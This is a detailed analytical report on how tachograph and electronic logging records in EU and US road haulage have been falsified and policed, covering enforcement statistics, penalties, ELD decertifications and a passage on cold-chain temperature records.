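| First digital tachograph | May 2006 | 31 December 2024 |
| Digital tachograph with a second motion source | October 2012 | 31 December 2024 |
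| Smart tachograph, version 1 | June 2019 | 18 August 2025 |

The deadlines were tight. Two weeks before the first deadline, member states agreed on a two-month "educational" period, according to the European Commission's *Summary Report* (2025) of the committee meeting. DevelopmentAid's *EU trucking companies meet smart tachograph deadline after delays*, a statement by the hauliers' union IRU, says device shortages and technical problems nearly derailed the transition.

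The tachograph requirement was extended to vans in July 2026. Within a week, German officers were finding some vans without tachographs and ordering them off the road, Trans.info reported.

Lorries that never leave their own country can still have older tachographs, so the weaknesses of the 2006 design will persist in domestic haulage until those lorries wear out.

### How the 1998 forecasts turned out

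Anderson examined a prototype eight years before the digital tachograph became compulsory, so his report offers a rare chance to compare a security forecast with what happened.

| Forecast in 1998 | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Old and new devices would run side by side for perhaps 15 years | The changeover took about 14 years | Right |
| Ghosting would survive, using one paper and one digital lorry | *Monitoring and Metering* says this fear was well founded | Probably right |
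| Sensors would remain open to attack | Sensor-level fraud became common despite encryption | Right |
| Less detailed records would make fraud harder to detect | Enforcement officers reported this in 2011 | Right |
| Hauliers from countries with weak enforcement would gain an advantage | They did, until other countries could prosecute offences committed abroad | Right, then largely fixed by law |
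| Cards would be unreliable, and drivers would destroy them to lose records | Deliberate damage occurs, but static destroys only about 1% a year, against failure rates of up to 7% in other heavy uses | Partly right |
| Criminals would forge cards in large numbers | Drivers misused genuine cards instead | Wrong |
| Criminals would build bogus vehicle units | There is no good public evidence either way | Unsettled |
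| Control could break down, causing hundreds of extra deaths | Enforcement continued, with no sign of a general breakdown | Not borne out |

Some of these results come from Anderson, who also wrote *Monitoring and Metering* and so was judging his own forecasts. The European Commission independently confirmed the sensor attacks and the harm caused by losing place names, even though it had good reason to defend the system. Those two forecasts are therefore better supported than the one about ghosting, which nobody seems to have measured.

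Anderson's forecast of mass forgery was wrong. It was based on a prototype in which every workshop, operator and inspector card held the same secrets, so a criminal who extracted them from one card could have forged any number of others. Anderson had seen this happen in satellite television, where pirates forced the broadcaster BSkyB to replace all its viewers' cards about once a year. The laboratory equipment for such an attack cost only about 150,000 ecus, and he expected forged tachograph cards to go on sale at ferry terminals and transport cafés.

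The final design used individual keys and certificates, so breaking into one driver's card would compromise only that card, not the whole system. Anderson had already observed that attacks were not widespread on cards that stored only individual secrets, such as mobile phone SIM cards. His prediction was wrong about the tachograph the EU eventually introduced, but his reasoning about the prototype may well have been right.

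The same applies to his warning of a breakdown if the EU introduced the prototype's technology in 2000, a date he called "totally unrealistic". The EU took six years longer and changed the cryptography, so his original warning was never tested.

### Was digital an improvement?

*Monitoring and Metering* concluded in 2020 that "the move from analogue to digital wasn't an improvement". It cited officials who thought that inspectors detected unrealistic journeys about as well as before, but that the tampering devices behind them had become more sophisticated and harder to find. It argued that more enforcement was needed.

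The European Commission had reported almost the opposite in 2011. It said enforcers widely agreed that the digital tachograph was a "great improvement" and a "tamper-proof way of recording driving data". It may have been a great improvement, but it can't have been tamper-proof, because the same document describes magnets, fake seals, duplicate cards and fraudulent workshops.

Neither side had the figures to settle whether digital tachographs reduced cheating. *Monitoring and Metering* notes that nobody had collected statistics comparing fraud on analogue and digital tachographs. The Commission had no historical data on fraud and only one set of national reports since the digital launch. Those reports counted about 300,000 offences involving recording equipment in nine million roadside checks in 2007–08, or roughly 3%. British authorities, however, reported fraud or manipulation in 10–20%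 of their checks. The higher British rate could equally reflect more cheating or officers who were better at choosing which lorries to stop.

The two verdicts may partly be about different people. A driver who was running late could once alter the clock or write a false name on a chart, and the digital tachograph made both much harder. It did much less to stop an operator with a cooperative workshop and money for a hidden device. If the verdicts do differ in this way, casual fraud probably fell and organised fraud did not, but this is an inference from how the devices work.

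The rough shares available are consistent with both kinds of cheating having survived. In British convictions from the 1990s, procedural fraud was the most common, followed by interference with the supply. European estimates from 2011 ranked card misuse first and manipulation devices second. The two sets of figures cover different countries and use different definitions, so they can't show a trend.

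Later official figures are no easier to interpret. The European Commission counted about 3.03 million offences against the road transport rules in 2021–22, up from 2.25 million in the previous two years. Yet the Commission's *Annexes to COM(2024)405* (2024) says that overall enforcement and compliance improved. Both could be true, since officers find more offences when they check more lorries or choose better which ones to check. The total is also a poor measure of tampering, because almost half of the offences found at the roadside concerned driving times, breaks and rest periods.

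There is still no good measure of how well the second-version smart tachograph has worked. EU Reporter's *Stronger and more unified enforcement of EU rules in international road transport*, which reproduces a Commission statement from August 2025, credits it with "greater anti-tampering resistance". The design supports that claim, but testing it convincingly would require tampering rates from random checks, broken down by generation of device.

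Police and inspectors still find suspected tampering. In November 2026, the Spanish Guardia Civil arrested two drivers after a roadside inspection (The Leader, *Two drivers arrested over tampered tachograph on AP-7 near Cartagena*, 2026). That month, Austrian police stopped a driver on the Tauern motorway and found 34 infringements and signs that he had manipulated his driving and rest records (Transport Online, *Poolse vrachtwagenchauffeur betrapt op manipulatie tachograaf*, 2026). The European Labour Authority's *Inspection innovations used during road transport inspections* describes a week of coordinated checks on 368 vehicles in which manipulation was also among the offences. Some of those checks were part of existing investigations, so they are weak evidence of how common tampering is among lorries in general.

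Newpost.gr's *Συνελήφθη οδηγός φορτηγού στην Ελευσίνα για επέμβαση στον ταχογράφο* (2026) reported that police in Elefsina, Greece, arrested a lorry driver over a magnet fitted to the vehicle's motion sensor. New sensors have had to resist or report magnetic interference since 2012. Either somebody had got past that protection, or the lorry had an older sensor, which was legal to keep if the lorry never worked abroad.

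## What did inspections, audits and penalties achieve?

Inspectors found more offences, and changes in the law closed some loopholes that had let drivers escape punishment. Nobody has shown that tampering fell as a result. The published figures count the offences inspectors found, and that number depends on how they chose and checked lorries as well as on what drivers did.

### Where inspectors look

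*Monitoring and Metering* compares several ways European countries have looked for false records. British inspectors stop lorries at the roadside for random checks and sometimes follow a suspect lorry across the country. Dutch inspectors prefer to visit a haulier's premises and go through its delivery documents, time sheets and fuel records. The Italian authorities use data from motorway toll booths to prosecute drivers whose average speed was over the limit. Britain also has a national network of number-plate cameras, which began around London as a defence against IRA bombs. Enforcers compare a sample of logged journeys with the camera data and examine the company more closely if the two don't match.

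These methods catch different frauds. A photograph of a lorry on the motorway at 3 a.m. contradicts a tachograph record that shows it parked, however well the tachograph encrypted the false signal. A camera would not expose ghosting, which inspectors usually have to visit the operator's office to find. A roadside officer sees only one lorry and its crew, but can check the seals and stop a driver who is over the limit from continuing.

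Drivers adapted to the Italian system. *Monitoring and Metering* notes that lorries often park just before the toll booths, presumably to lower their average speed. This avoids prosecution but uses up the time the driver gained by speeding, unless he needed a break anyway.

Germany built fleet-management systems that check tachograph data against fuel, delivery and payroll data, and the police can use the results. Britain has similar systems, but only the employer sees the infringements unless the police decide to inspect the company.

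### Roadside and office checks compared

EU countries must check at least 3% of the days that drivers work. They averaged 4.7% in 2021–22, according to the European Commission's latest enforcement report, *Implementation in 2021-2022 of Regulation (EC) No 561/2006* (2024). Six countries fell short of the minimum, and coverage ranged from 0.5% in Malta to 21.3% in Romania.

| 2021–22 | Roadside | Hauliers' premises |
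|---|---|---|
| Working days checked | 72.4 million | 39.3 million |
| Drivers checked | 3.75 million | 0.58 million |
| Working days checked per driver | 19 | 67 |
| Offences found | 1.53 million | 1.50 million |
| Offences per 100 working days | 2.11 | 3.81 |
| The same rate in 2019–20 | 1.82 | 2.59 |

An office check covers over three times as much of each driver's work and an average of seven drivers from the same firm. That makes it much better suited to finding ghosting and other frauds that depend on nobody comparing two records.

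The European Commission concludes that checks at premises are more efficient than roadside checks. They clearly find more offences per working day, but the report doesn't give the officer hours for each kind of check. The Commission describes the premises checks as targeted and the roadside checks as random, so some of the difference probably comes from choosing worse firms. Nearly a third of the offences at premises were for missing driving-time records, which could mean destroyed evidence or just bad filing.

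Countries have moved towards checks at company premises, though by less than the headline figure suggests. The European Commission's *Social rules in road transport* (2024) puts the premises share of checks at 47%, up from 40% two years earlier and 18% in 2009–10. But 47% matches the simple average of the 27 national percentages, which gives Malta the same weight as Germany. Calculated from the total number of days, the share is about 35%, up from 31% two years earlier. Germany still did 83% of its checking at the roadside, while the Netherlands did 69% at premises, up from 14% in 2019–20.

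Office raids also let the police avoid relying on digital signatures in court. *Monitoring and Metering* reports that digital tachographs brought these signatures before judges in large numbers for the first time. They appeared as long strings of characters on small printed tickets, and there was no approved equipment for verifying them. The police used ordinary evidence procedure instead. They copied the haulier's disk, sealed the copies in evidence bags, gave one to the defence and kept a paper log of the copying.

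### How operators used the differences between countries

German police enforced the driving-hours rules much more vigorously than Italian police. Under the paper system, according to *Monitoring and Metering*, an Italian driver who didn't normally use a chart would put one in to cross the Alps, while a German driver going the other way took his out. Everybody on the same road therefore faced the same level of enforcement. Digital records changed this, because an Italian haulier could keep its data on a computer in Rome, where only Italian inspectors would look at them, even if the lorry spent most of its time in Germany. A driver working between France and the Netherlands could likewise put paper documents out of Dutch inspectors' reach by keeping them at a French depot.

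The EU responded by letting a country punish some offences committed elsewhere. *Monitoring and Metering* (2020) presented this as a fix already in place, under which German authorities could prosecute an Italian driver who couldn't show satisfactory records for the week before he crossed the border. *The FO v Ministère public (Sanctions extraterritoriales) case* (Cunha Rodrigues, 2021) describes how France's Court of Cassation asked the EU's Court of Justice whether France could prosecute a driver for acts committed in Germany. The Court ruled in September 2021 that countries could not penalise breaches of the tachograph law that took place in another member state. They could still fine a driver for exceeding his hours abroad.

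For almost three years, the law treated a falsified tachograph record more leniently than the long hours it hid. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1258* (2024) closed this gap. Since May 2024, a country has been able to penalise a driver or haulier for a tachograph offence it detects, even if the offence took place in another member state or outside the EU, provided nobody has already imposed a penalty for it.

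Foreign drivers summoned to court in Britain often failed to appear, so Britain collected their fines at the roadside.

Foreign lorries still account for more than their share of offences. In the European Commission's figures, they made up 36% of the vehicles checked at the roadside, but foreign drivers committed 49% of the offences, or about 1.7 times as many per vehicle as domestic drivers. This doesn't show that foreign hauliers are less honest, because international drivers work longer routes and officers may pick out foreign lorries that already look suspicious. Joint enforcement remains patchy. Countries must hold at least six coordinated roadside checks a year with a neighbour or another member state, but only 10 of the 22 that supplied information did so.

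### Controls on workshops, seals and operators

Much of the current tachograph law, Regulation 165/2014, concerns the people who handle the device. It requires each country to approve the workshops that install, inspect and repair tachographs, and to make sure they are competent and reputable. Authorities must audit every workshop's procedures at least every two years, although they can do this without visiting. They must also carry out unannounced technical audits of at least 10% of workshops each year.

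An unannounced audit is the more useful check on a corrupt fitter because it covers the calibrations and installations themselves. But at the minimum rate of 10% of workshops a year, a workshop gets one visit a decade on average. If authorities kept to that rate and chose workshops at random, a workshop would have a 59% chance of going five years without a visit. Authorities can do better by concentrating on workshops they already suspect.

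Workshop cards expire after a year at most, and the authority has to confirm the workshop's competence and reputation before renewing one. If a workshop loses its approval, it loses its cards too. The law also requires countries to prevent conflicts of interest between workshops and hauliers, but they can choose the measures.

The rules on seals account for innocent damage. Every seal carries a registered mark that identifies the business that applied it, though not necessarily the mechanic. If somebody has to break a seal to repair the lorry, the driver must carry a written statement of when and why, and an approved workshop must replace the seal within seven days. A broken seal with no statement is therefore more suspicious than it was in the 1990s, when a haulier could say that steam cleaning had broken it. Officers who break a seal during a check must also document it and record the numbers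 of the old and new seals.

At the inspection every two years, the workshop checks the seals, looks for manipulation devices or traces of them, and measures the tyres, because their size affects the recorded distance. The haulier knows when this inspection is coming, so the inspection is probably better at finding faults and bad calibration than at catching deliberate fraud.

The European Parliament and Council also made hauliers liable for their drivers' tachograph offences. Countries may limit this to cases where the haulier broke its own duties, which include training drivers, checking regularly that they use the tachograph correctly and not giving them incentives to misuse it. This partly addresses the problem in the Southampton case, where the managers' convictions failed because the prosecution could not prove they knew the charts were false. A manager who never compares time sheets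 with tachograph records may now be in breach for that alone.

Two other provisions make cases easier to prove. Hauliers must keep their records for at least a year and hand them over on request. Vehicles may not carry any device that could be used to falsify the data, so an inspector who finds one should not have to spend months showing that the firm used it, as the examiner in Wisbech did. Countries must also ban the manufacture, advertising and sale of such devices.

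Countries search national card registers through TACHOnet. These registers include each driver's date of birth and driving licence number, so a missing middle name should be less of an obstacle. Roadside officers may also have access to the registers to check whether a card is still valid.

### Choosing which lorries to stop

A roadside officer can check only a small fraction of passing lorries, and the smart tachograph's radio link helps him choose which ones to stop. The tachograph sends data only in response to an officer's reader, and the officer needs a control card to decode it. According to CORTE, ETF, IRU and SQUARIS Consultants, the data includes yes-or-no entries about the previous ten days, such as whether anybody drove without a valid card or whether the motion sensor's readings conflicted with the second source of motion data. It also includes numbers and dates, such as how often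 the power failed and when a workshop last calibrated the unit.

A remote reading is not proof of an offence. The European Parliament and Council prohibited automatic fines based on one, so an officer has to stop the lorry and confirm the suspicion. The authorities must delete the data within three hours unless the data indicate possible manipulation. Countries had to equip their officers with readers by August 2024, but only "to an appropriate extent", which doesn't specify how many.

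Remote reading works only if the tachograph has detected something wrong. A false signal that agrees with the second motion source would raise no warning, and the older tachographs still in domestic use don't have the radio link. The law therefore still allows random checks. Officers can also use a haulier's past record. Since 2022 the EU has had a common formula for rating each firm's risk, and countries must make the ratings available at the roadside.

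Choosing better which lorries to stop raises the share of stops that find manipulation, even if drivers cheat as much as before. In an invented example, 1,000 lorries pass a checkpoint and 50 have manipulated tachographs. The reader gives a warning for 30 of the 50, and also for 48 lorries that have only a loose connection or another fault. If officers stop all 78, they find manipulation in 38% of them. If they stopped 78 at random, they would find it in about 5%. The targeted stops succeed almost eight times as often, but they still miss 20 of the lorries with manipulated tachographs.

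### Britain's roadside fines

The best-documented change in penalties was in Britain. Before March 2018, examiners from the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA) could fine a driver at the roadside only for offences committed that day or still going on, according to DVSA's *Drivers' hours*. Since then they have been able to fine drivers for offences from the previous 28 days, with up to five fines of up to £300 each, or a maximum of £1,500 per stop.

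*Monitoring and Metering* says this led to a "near-tenfold increase in fines". The official figures for the first year, in DVSA's *Historical drivers' hours offences* (2019), show a smaller rise:

| | Year before the change | First year after |
|---|---|---|
| Roadside checks of drivers' hours | 80,418 | 73,147 |
| Fixed penalties | 4,236 | 19,723 |
| Total value | £478,400 | £3,653,450 |
| Penalties per 100 checks | 5.3 | 27.0 |
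| Average penalty | £113 | £185 |

Examiners issued 4.7 times as many penalties, worth 7.6 times as much, while doing 9% fewer checks. (DVSA gives the increases as 465% and 763%, but these are the new totals as percentages of the old ones. The actual increases are 366% and 664%.)

Changes in drivers' behaviour explain almost none of this. DVSA told a reader that examiners had always seen these offences in the records, but used to have to take the driver to court over them. The number of penalties also overstates the number of offenders, because one driver can now receive five. In principle, fewer than 4,000 drivers could account for all 19,723.

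The reform did make breaking the rules more expensive. Fines averaged about £6 per check before the change and £50 after it. That may well have deterred some drivers, but the first-year figures can't show it. A fall in penalties per 100 checks over the following years would be better evidence, provided examiners kept choosing lorries in the same way.

### More detection or less cheating?

The EU totals have the same problem. Offences found at premises rose from about 890,000 in 2019–20 to 1.50 million in 2021–22. Inspectors checked more days, but at the old rate of offences per day this would have added only about 130,000. The other 480,000 or so came from a higher rate. Hauliers may have behaved worse, or inspectors may have picked worse hauliers or become better at reading the records. The totals are consistent with all three explanations.

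The EU category closest to tampering itself is offences involving recording equipment. Their share of all offences rose from 9% to 12%, which implies an increase in number from roughly 200,000 to 360,000, or from one per 540 working days checked to one per 310. But the European Commission includes faulty equipment in this category, as well as equipment that somebody has misused or manipulated.

National detection rates range from 0.08 to 12.40 offences per 100 working days, a factor of 155. Most of that gap must come from how countries check and what they count, because drivers' compliance is very unlikely to vary that much between countries, especially when many drivers use the same roads.

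The number of officers taking part in checks rose from 54,679 to 60,040, but the number trained to analyse digital tachograph records fell from 20,058 to 17,081. The stock of equipment for analysing these records fell by more than a third, to 8,336 units. The European Commission calls this a continuous decline in enforcement capacity. The decline makes it harder to believe that inspectors really got better at finding sophisticated tampering.

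A little evidence suggests that checks change behaviour. Some countries told the Commission that employers and drivers had learned the working-time rules through more frequent checks and had corrected their practices. This is the opinion of the authorities that do the checking, and it concerns working-time rules, which people can break out of ignorance, whereas fitting a manipulation device is always deliberate.

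The Commission wants to reduce "clean" checks, in which officers find nothing wrong. Stopping only suspicious lorries helps catch offenders, but it removes a country's best measure of whether enforcement is working. The only straightforward way to estimate how common cheating is is to check a random sample of lorries, most of which will be clean. Keeping a small share of stops random would preserve that measure while adding only a modest number of clean checks.

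### When does cheating pay?

For an operator who thinks only about money, cheating pays when the gain is greater than the chance of detection times the penalty:

*G > p × F*

Here *G* is the gain from one false record, *p* is the chance that an inspector detects it and *F* is the penalty. With the £200 fine for falsification in Britain in 1998 and an assumed 1-in-100 chance of detection, the expected cost of a false record is £2. The chance of detection would be roughly 1 in 100 if inspectors checked 4.7% of working days, the recent EU average, and recognised one in five of the false records they saw.

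Suppose each false record saves the haulier a day's wages, or £60. That gain is 30 times the expected cost. The profit would disappear if inspectors caught 30% of false records with the fine unchanged, or if the fine rose to £6,000 with the detection rate unchanged.

Losing the operator's licence is a much larger penalty, because a haulier can't trade without one. If the licence is worth £100,000 to the firm and every detected falsification leads to revocation, the expected cost of a false record rises from £2 to £1,002, and cheating no longer pays. But if only one detection in 50 leads to revocation, the expected cost is £22 and cheating still pays. With these numbers, cheating stops paying when about one detection in 17 leads to revocation.

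So the threat of losing a licence deters operators only if authorities do take licences away. In Britain, DVSA can't revoke a licence itself and has to refer the operator to a traffic commissioner, an independent regulator who can restrict or revoke it.

Revocation is a more powerful penalty when a firm cheats repeatedly. Two drivers who each falsify a record on 250 days a year produce 500 false records. If inspectors detect 1 in 100, the firm can expect about five detections a year. Fines alone would cost it £1,000 a year, while it saves £30,000 in wages. If the first detection ended the business, the firm would last about ten weeks on average. This assumes that every record carries the same independent risk. A firm with a well-hidden device would last longer, because inspectors who miss the device once will probably miss it again.

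The person who pays the penalty also often isn't the one who gains from the offence. DVSA issues its roadside fines to the driver, while much of the gain from long hours goes to the haulier. Drivers can nominate their employer to pay, but if the employer refuses, the driver is left with the fine while the employer keeps the profit. Rules that make hauliers liable and put their licences at risk are meant to correct this.

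The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Joined Cases C-870/19 and C-871/19* (2021) held that a driver who fails to produce record sheets for the current day and the previous 28 days commits one offence and receives one penalty, however many sheets are missing. A country that wants to deter drivers from withholding a month of records therefore needs to set that single penalty high.

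Penalties for long hours can also push drivers to falsify their records. A driver who has exceeded the limit can leave an accurate record and be fined up to £300 if a British examiner reads it, or falsify it and hope the examiner doesn't notice. If examiners recognise one false record in five, the penalty for falsification must exceed £1,500 to make the accurate record cheaper on average. Courts can impose much heavier penalties, and have sent people to prison for falsifying records. But the 2018 reform increased the penalty for drivers who accurately recorded long hours, and unless the expected penalty for a false record rose with it, some drivers had more reason to cheat than before.

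## What happened in the United States, where makers certify their own logging devices?

In the United States, inspectors found far fewer breaches of the rules on drivers' hours after electronic logging became compulsory, but crashes did not fall. Regulators have since accused some device suppliers of falsifying logs for their customers.

Until December 2017, American truck drivers could write their hours in a paper logbook. Since then, nearly all have had to use an electronic logging device (ELD), which uses engine data to record when the truck is moving. Some short-haul work is exempt, and so are trucks with engines made before 2000.

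American logging devices do much the same job as digital tachographs, but their makers certify them. A European tachograph has to pass independent security approval before it can be sold. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates American trucking, published a detailed specification in December 2015 and left the testing to the makers. A maker registers online and certifies that it has tested each model and version sufficiently, according to an FMCSA notice about the online form. The device then goes on a public list from which hauliers choose. Canada has a similar mandate but requires third-party certification, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *FMCSA Revokes 10 ELDs* (2023).

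### Taking devices off the list

FMCSA's main sanction against a maker is to revoke the device's listing. Every notice that FMCSA (2025) published that year gives hauliers up to 60 days to replace the device, and in the meantime their drivers go back to paper logs or logging software. After the deadline, inspectors treat any driver still using the device as having no record and order them off the road. If the maker corrects the faults, FMCSA puts the device back on the list.

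Hauliers bear much of the cost, because they have to buy another device even if they didn't know anything was wrong with the first. A haulier that chose the device to cheat can keep paper logs for two months, and these are easier to falsify.

FMCSA had revoked 308 devices by December 2025, according to FreightWaves' *Inside DOT’s New ELD Approval Overhaul, What Changed and Why It Matters*. For 2025 alone, Transport Topics' *FMCSA Toughens ELD Certification Process* gives 25 removals, while Bulk Transporter's *FMCSA overhauls flawed ELD vetting process* (2025) gives 62 new entries on the revoked list. The higher figure fits better with later reports. FMCSA removed four devices in January 2026 and 12 more in May (FMCSA, 2026), and Overdrive's *FMCSA pulls another dozen ELDs from registry* puts the total since January 2025 at 79.

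On 12 November 2026, FMCSA took 133 devices off its list, the most it has ever removed at once. Lockridge (2026) reported in *FMCSA Removes 100-plus ELDs From its Certified Device List* that FMCSA revoked 121 of them and the providers withdrew the other 12. One was back on the list by 20 November, according to FleetOwner's *FMCSA reinstates Forza ELD after temporary removal from approved device list* (2026).

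These figures don't show how many devices were fraudulent. The standard reason FMCSA gives in its routine notices, that the company failed to meet the minimum technical requirements, could apply to a badly written program as easily as to one designed for cheating.

### How revoked devices came back

Some revoked devices returned under their own names. FMCSA revoked CI ELD Logs around the beginning of December 2023, reinstated it, and had revoked it again by early March. Two of the five devices in the later batch had this history, according to Lockridge (2024), in *FMCSA Revokes 5 ELDs from Registered List*.

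Others may have returned under new names. FMCSA said that self-certification had let makers register revoked devices again. Two of the 12 devices it revoked in May 2026 shared an address and ownership with a third device that drivers had linked to log editing.

A device with a new name can also run old software. Researchers at NMFTA, an American freight association, found that dozens of registered devices may run on the same few software platforms, so a fault can remain in use after any one device is removed (Wilkens 2026, *Uncovering the ELD Software Security Gaps*). Selling one program under several brands is a normal business practice and no evidence of fraud. But it means that FMCSA was policing a list of brands when it needed to police the software those brands shared.

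In December 2025 FMCSA announced what it called a complete overhaul of its vetting. According to the announcement, which the California Trucking Association reposted, staff would verify each applicant's contact details, technical specifications and pictures of the device, and compare new applications with the lists of active, inactive, revoked and pending devices. These checks should make it harder for a maker to come back under another name, but they reveal much less about what the device does in a truck. Lockridge (2025) pointed out in *FMCSA Cracks Down on Fraudulent ELDs With New Vetting System* that FMCSA did not require an independent test.

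It's too early to judge the overhaul. The record removal came 11 months later. FMCSA may have been clearing out devices registered under the old system, or the new checks may have let bad ones through. Knowing when the 133 devices joined the list would help determine which explanation is right.

### What the falsified logs looked like

FMCSA said that some providers involved in the November revocations allegedly ran a support line that hauliers could call to have driving time erased and rest periods invented while the truck was on the road. Others allegedly supplied falsified logs during roadside inspections.

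In both cases the weak point was the stored data. European device tampering mostly happened at the sensor, whereas an American cheat could leave the sensor alone and have a cooperative provider rewrite the record later.

Implausible speeds exposed some of these logs as false. FMCSA found trucks apparently travelling at up to 130 mph, because the logs understated the driving time but not the distance. A 520-mile trip takes eight hours at 65 mph, so a log that shows only four hours implies an average of 130 mph. British examiners used the same arithmetic to catch false paper charts.

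Overdrive reported that inspectors have trouble detecting logs that somebody has made up entirely. It also reported that drivers at a 200-truck fleet alleged, in sworn declarations for a court case, that their device came with an on-demand editing service that routinely gave them extra hours.

Ghost-driver schemes also continued after the switch to electronic logs. FreightWaves describes a crash near Williamsburg, Virginia, in which a truck killed three people while its operator was running a ghost-driver scheme managed from Lithuania.

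Nobody has a reliable figure for how common any of this is. Inspectors reported finding ELD fraud "every shift, at least once or twice", but they don't choose trucks at random. Since April 2026, a false log that results from tampering has been enough to put a driver out of service, according to Overdrive's *ELD tampering officially an out-of-service violation* (2026). The Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance, which writes the out-of-service criteria, then made tampering a focus of its three-day inspection drive in May.

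The alliance used the results to compare safety records. *ELD Tampering Associated With Higher Crash Rates and Out of Service Rates* (Lockridge, 2026) reports that hauliers that inspectors cited for tampering had an estimated crash rate 55.7% higher than the rest. The alliance warns that this is only an association. A firm that falsifies logs may also neglect its brakes, and inspectors may look harder at firms with a bad record. But the comparison group must include some firms whose tampering nobody noticed, which would make the gap look smaller than it is.

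### Did the mandate make the roads safer?

The Department of Transportation predicted in 2015 that the mandate would prevent 1,844 crashes, 562 injuries and 26 deaths a year. *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2021) tested the mandate's effects using four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes between January 2017 and 1 September 2018, according to the University of Arkansas' *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices*.

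The researchers used difference-in-differences. Many large hauliers had installed the devices years earlier, so the mandate changed little for them, and eight of these firms served as a control group. The researchers compared the change in small hauliers' records after the mandate with the change at the eight large firms. Anything that affected both groups equally, such as a hard winter, should cancel out.

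Enforcement was light until the end of March 2018 and strict from April. The researchers gave their early results in MHL News' *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, where the changes from 2017 to 2018 differ sharply by size of firm:

| | Independent owner-operators | Firms with 2–6 trucks | Large hauliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional hours violations | From 10.6% of inspections to 8.0%, then 6.0% | Large fall | Almost no change |
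| Unsafe driving violations per week | +43.4% | +18.6% | +6.5% |
| Crashes per week | +11.6% | Roughly the same rise | Slight fall, not statistically significant |

The published study found 43% fewer hours violations among firms with a single truck, in line with the raw figures. It estimated that unsafe driving, such as speeding and following too closely, rose 26%, well below the raw 43.4%. Some of the raw rise was probably unrelated to the mandate, since even the large firms had 6.5% more violations. On crashes, the study concluded only that small firms' numbers did not fall relative to large firms' and may have risen.

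Criminologists call this pattern offence displacement: people under closer watch for one offence commit more of another. Most of these drivers earn according to how much they haul, so an hour off the road costs them money. A driver who used to cover 660 miles in 12 hours averaged 55 mph. Held to the American limit of 11 hours, the same driver has to average 60 mph to earn as much. The device records the hours and does nothing to stop the speeding. (European lorries have speed limiters, which should leave less room for this particular response.)

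The fall in hours violations is the clearest finding, because it was large, happened quickly and grew when enforcement tightened. But if some drivers switched from an obviously false paper log to a convincing false electronic one, the data would show them as having improved. The study can't separate those drivers from the ones who stopped breaking the hours rules.

The crash result is weaker. The researchers adjusted for total freight volumes and the number of registered hauliers, but neither measures how many miles small firms drove. If small firms carried a larger share of the freight in 2018, they would have had more crashes for that reason alone. The data also cover only five months of strict enforcement.

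The lack of a fall in crashes also doesn't refute the official forecast, which was that the mandate would prevent 26 deaths a year. That is about 0.5% of the deaths in American large-truck crashes in 2024, too few to distinguish from ordinary year-to-year variation. A real increase in crashes would weaken the case for the mandate much more, but the study found only some evidence of one.

Other researchers' figures on speeding show the opposite. CCJ's *An alternative take on speeding violation rates under the ELD mandate* quotes an analyst who compared the eight months before April 2018 with the eight months after and found a "very dramatic decrease" across the industry. Hauliers often buy tracking systems along with the logging devices, and he credited the decrease to these systems, which show managers how fast their drivers are going. He did not dispute the crash findings.

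Both results could be right. The analyst's figures cover the whole industry, including large fleets, which unlike owner-operators have managers to watch the speed data. He also compared August through March with April through November, which mixes the effect of enforcement with that of the seasons. The three researchers compared the same months of each year, which is the safer design.

Later figures don't resolve the disagreement. The share of drivers with speeding violations rose from 4.45% in 2018 to 5.07% in 2023, according to FreightWaves' *DOT*, but both years came after the mandate. Overdrive's *ELDs and highway safety* (2022) found more truck crashes, injuries and deaths in the four years after the mandate than in the four years before, but it didn't adjust for other changes. A government report said confounding factors made it hard to isolate the mandate's effect on safety.

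Whether the trade was bad depends on how dangerous fatigue is compared with speeding. The University of Arkansas summary cites research that links fatal truck crashes much more strongly to unsafe driving than to fatigue. That comparison probably understates the danger of fatigue, because police rarely record fatigue.

### Makers whose customers want a lenient device

Hauliers buy the logging devices that are meant to catch their own drivers breaking the rules, so a maker that refuses to edit logs can lose business to one that agrees. Overdrive's *FMCSA overhauls ELD vetting after logs-tampering craze* mentions vendors who cold-called hauliers and offered to help them cheat.

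Many hauliers don't want such help. The large firms in the study's control group bought the devices years before they had to, and had very few hours violations. Honest firms also lose work to competitors who drive longer hours, which may be one reason the American Trucking Associations, the industry's main trade body, wants tougher rules. So most makers probably sell devices that keep accurate records, while a minority sell devices that let hauliers falsify them. Self-certification put both kinds on the same official list, where an inspector or an honest buyer could not easily tell them apart.

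A corrupt maker with access to its customers' logs can do more damage than the corrupt fitters of the 1990s, because it can alter the logs of every fleet it serves, while a fitter had to work on each lorry in turn. But investigating one maker can also expose many hauliers at once, and revoking its device removes it from all their trucks.

Lockridge (2026) reports in *How ATA Wants to Fix ELD Certification* that the trade body proposes independent certification, better fraud detection and closer oversight of providers. Independent certification alone would stop makers from listing devices that plainly fail the specification. It would do less to prevent log editing through the support lines, because a laboratory tests the device a maker submits, and the alleged editing took place after the device was in the truck. Catching such editing requires checking what providers do with the logs for as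 long as they hold them.

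## How have temperature records in the cold chain been falsified?

Keeping no record is the simplest way to hide a warm journey, and inspectors have mostly found missing records. They have also caught a manufacturer inventing transport temperatures. The public evidence comes mainly from a few inspections in Taiwan and China, and is much more limited than the evidence on tachographs. There is no cold-chain equivalent of the British survey of 1,060 convictions, and nobody knows how common falsification is.

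Customers give the cold chain a protection against false records that road haulage lacks, because they usually lose money if a temperature record is false, and they can check it.

### What the rules require

The rules differ most in how closely they specify the recorder. China's rules for medicines are the most detailed. *药品经营质量管理规范现场检查指导原则*, the checklist Chinese inspectors use for drug distributors, covers the lorry's equipment and what the recipient must do with the data. *药品经营和使用质量监督管理办法* (2023), issued by China's market regulator and in force since January 2024, forbids distributors to invent or alter transport records.

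| | The recorder | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| EU, quick-frozen food (Regulation 37/2005) | Logs air temperature at frequent, regular intervals and meets a European technical standard | Keeps proof that the instrument meets the standard, and dated recordings for at least a year |
| EU, medicines (2013 distribution guidelines) | Needs calibration at least once a year | Reports any deviation to the distributor and recipient, and gives customers temperature evidence if they ask |
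| US, food (2016 transport rule) | No particular type | Keeps to the temperature the shipper sets in writing, and shows on request that it did |
| US, medicines (federal licensing guidelines for wholesalers) | Equipment or logs for storage, with no set recorder for the lorry | Stores medicines at the temperature on the label |
| China, frozen food (standard GB 31605-2020) | Monitors temperature during the trip | Keeps the food at −18 °C or colder and keeps records |
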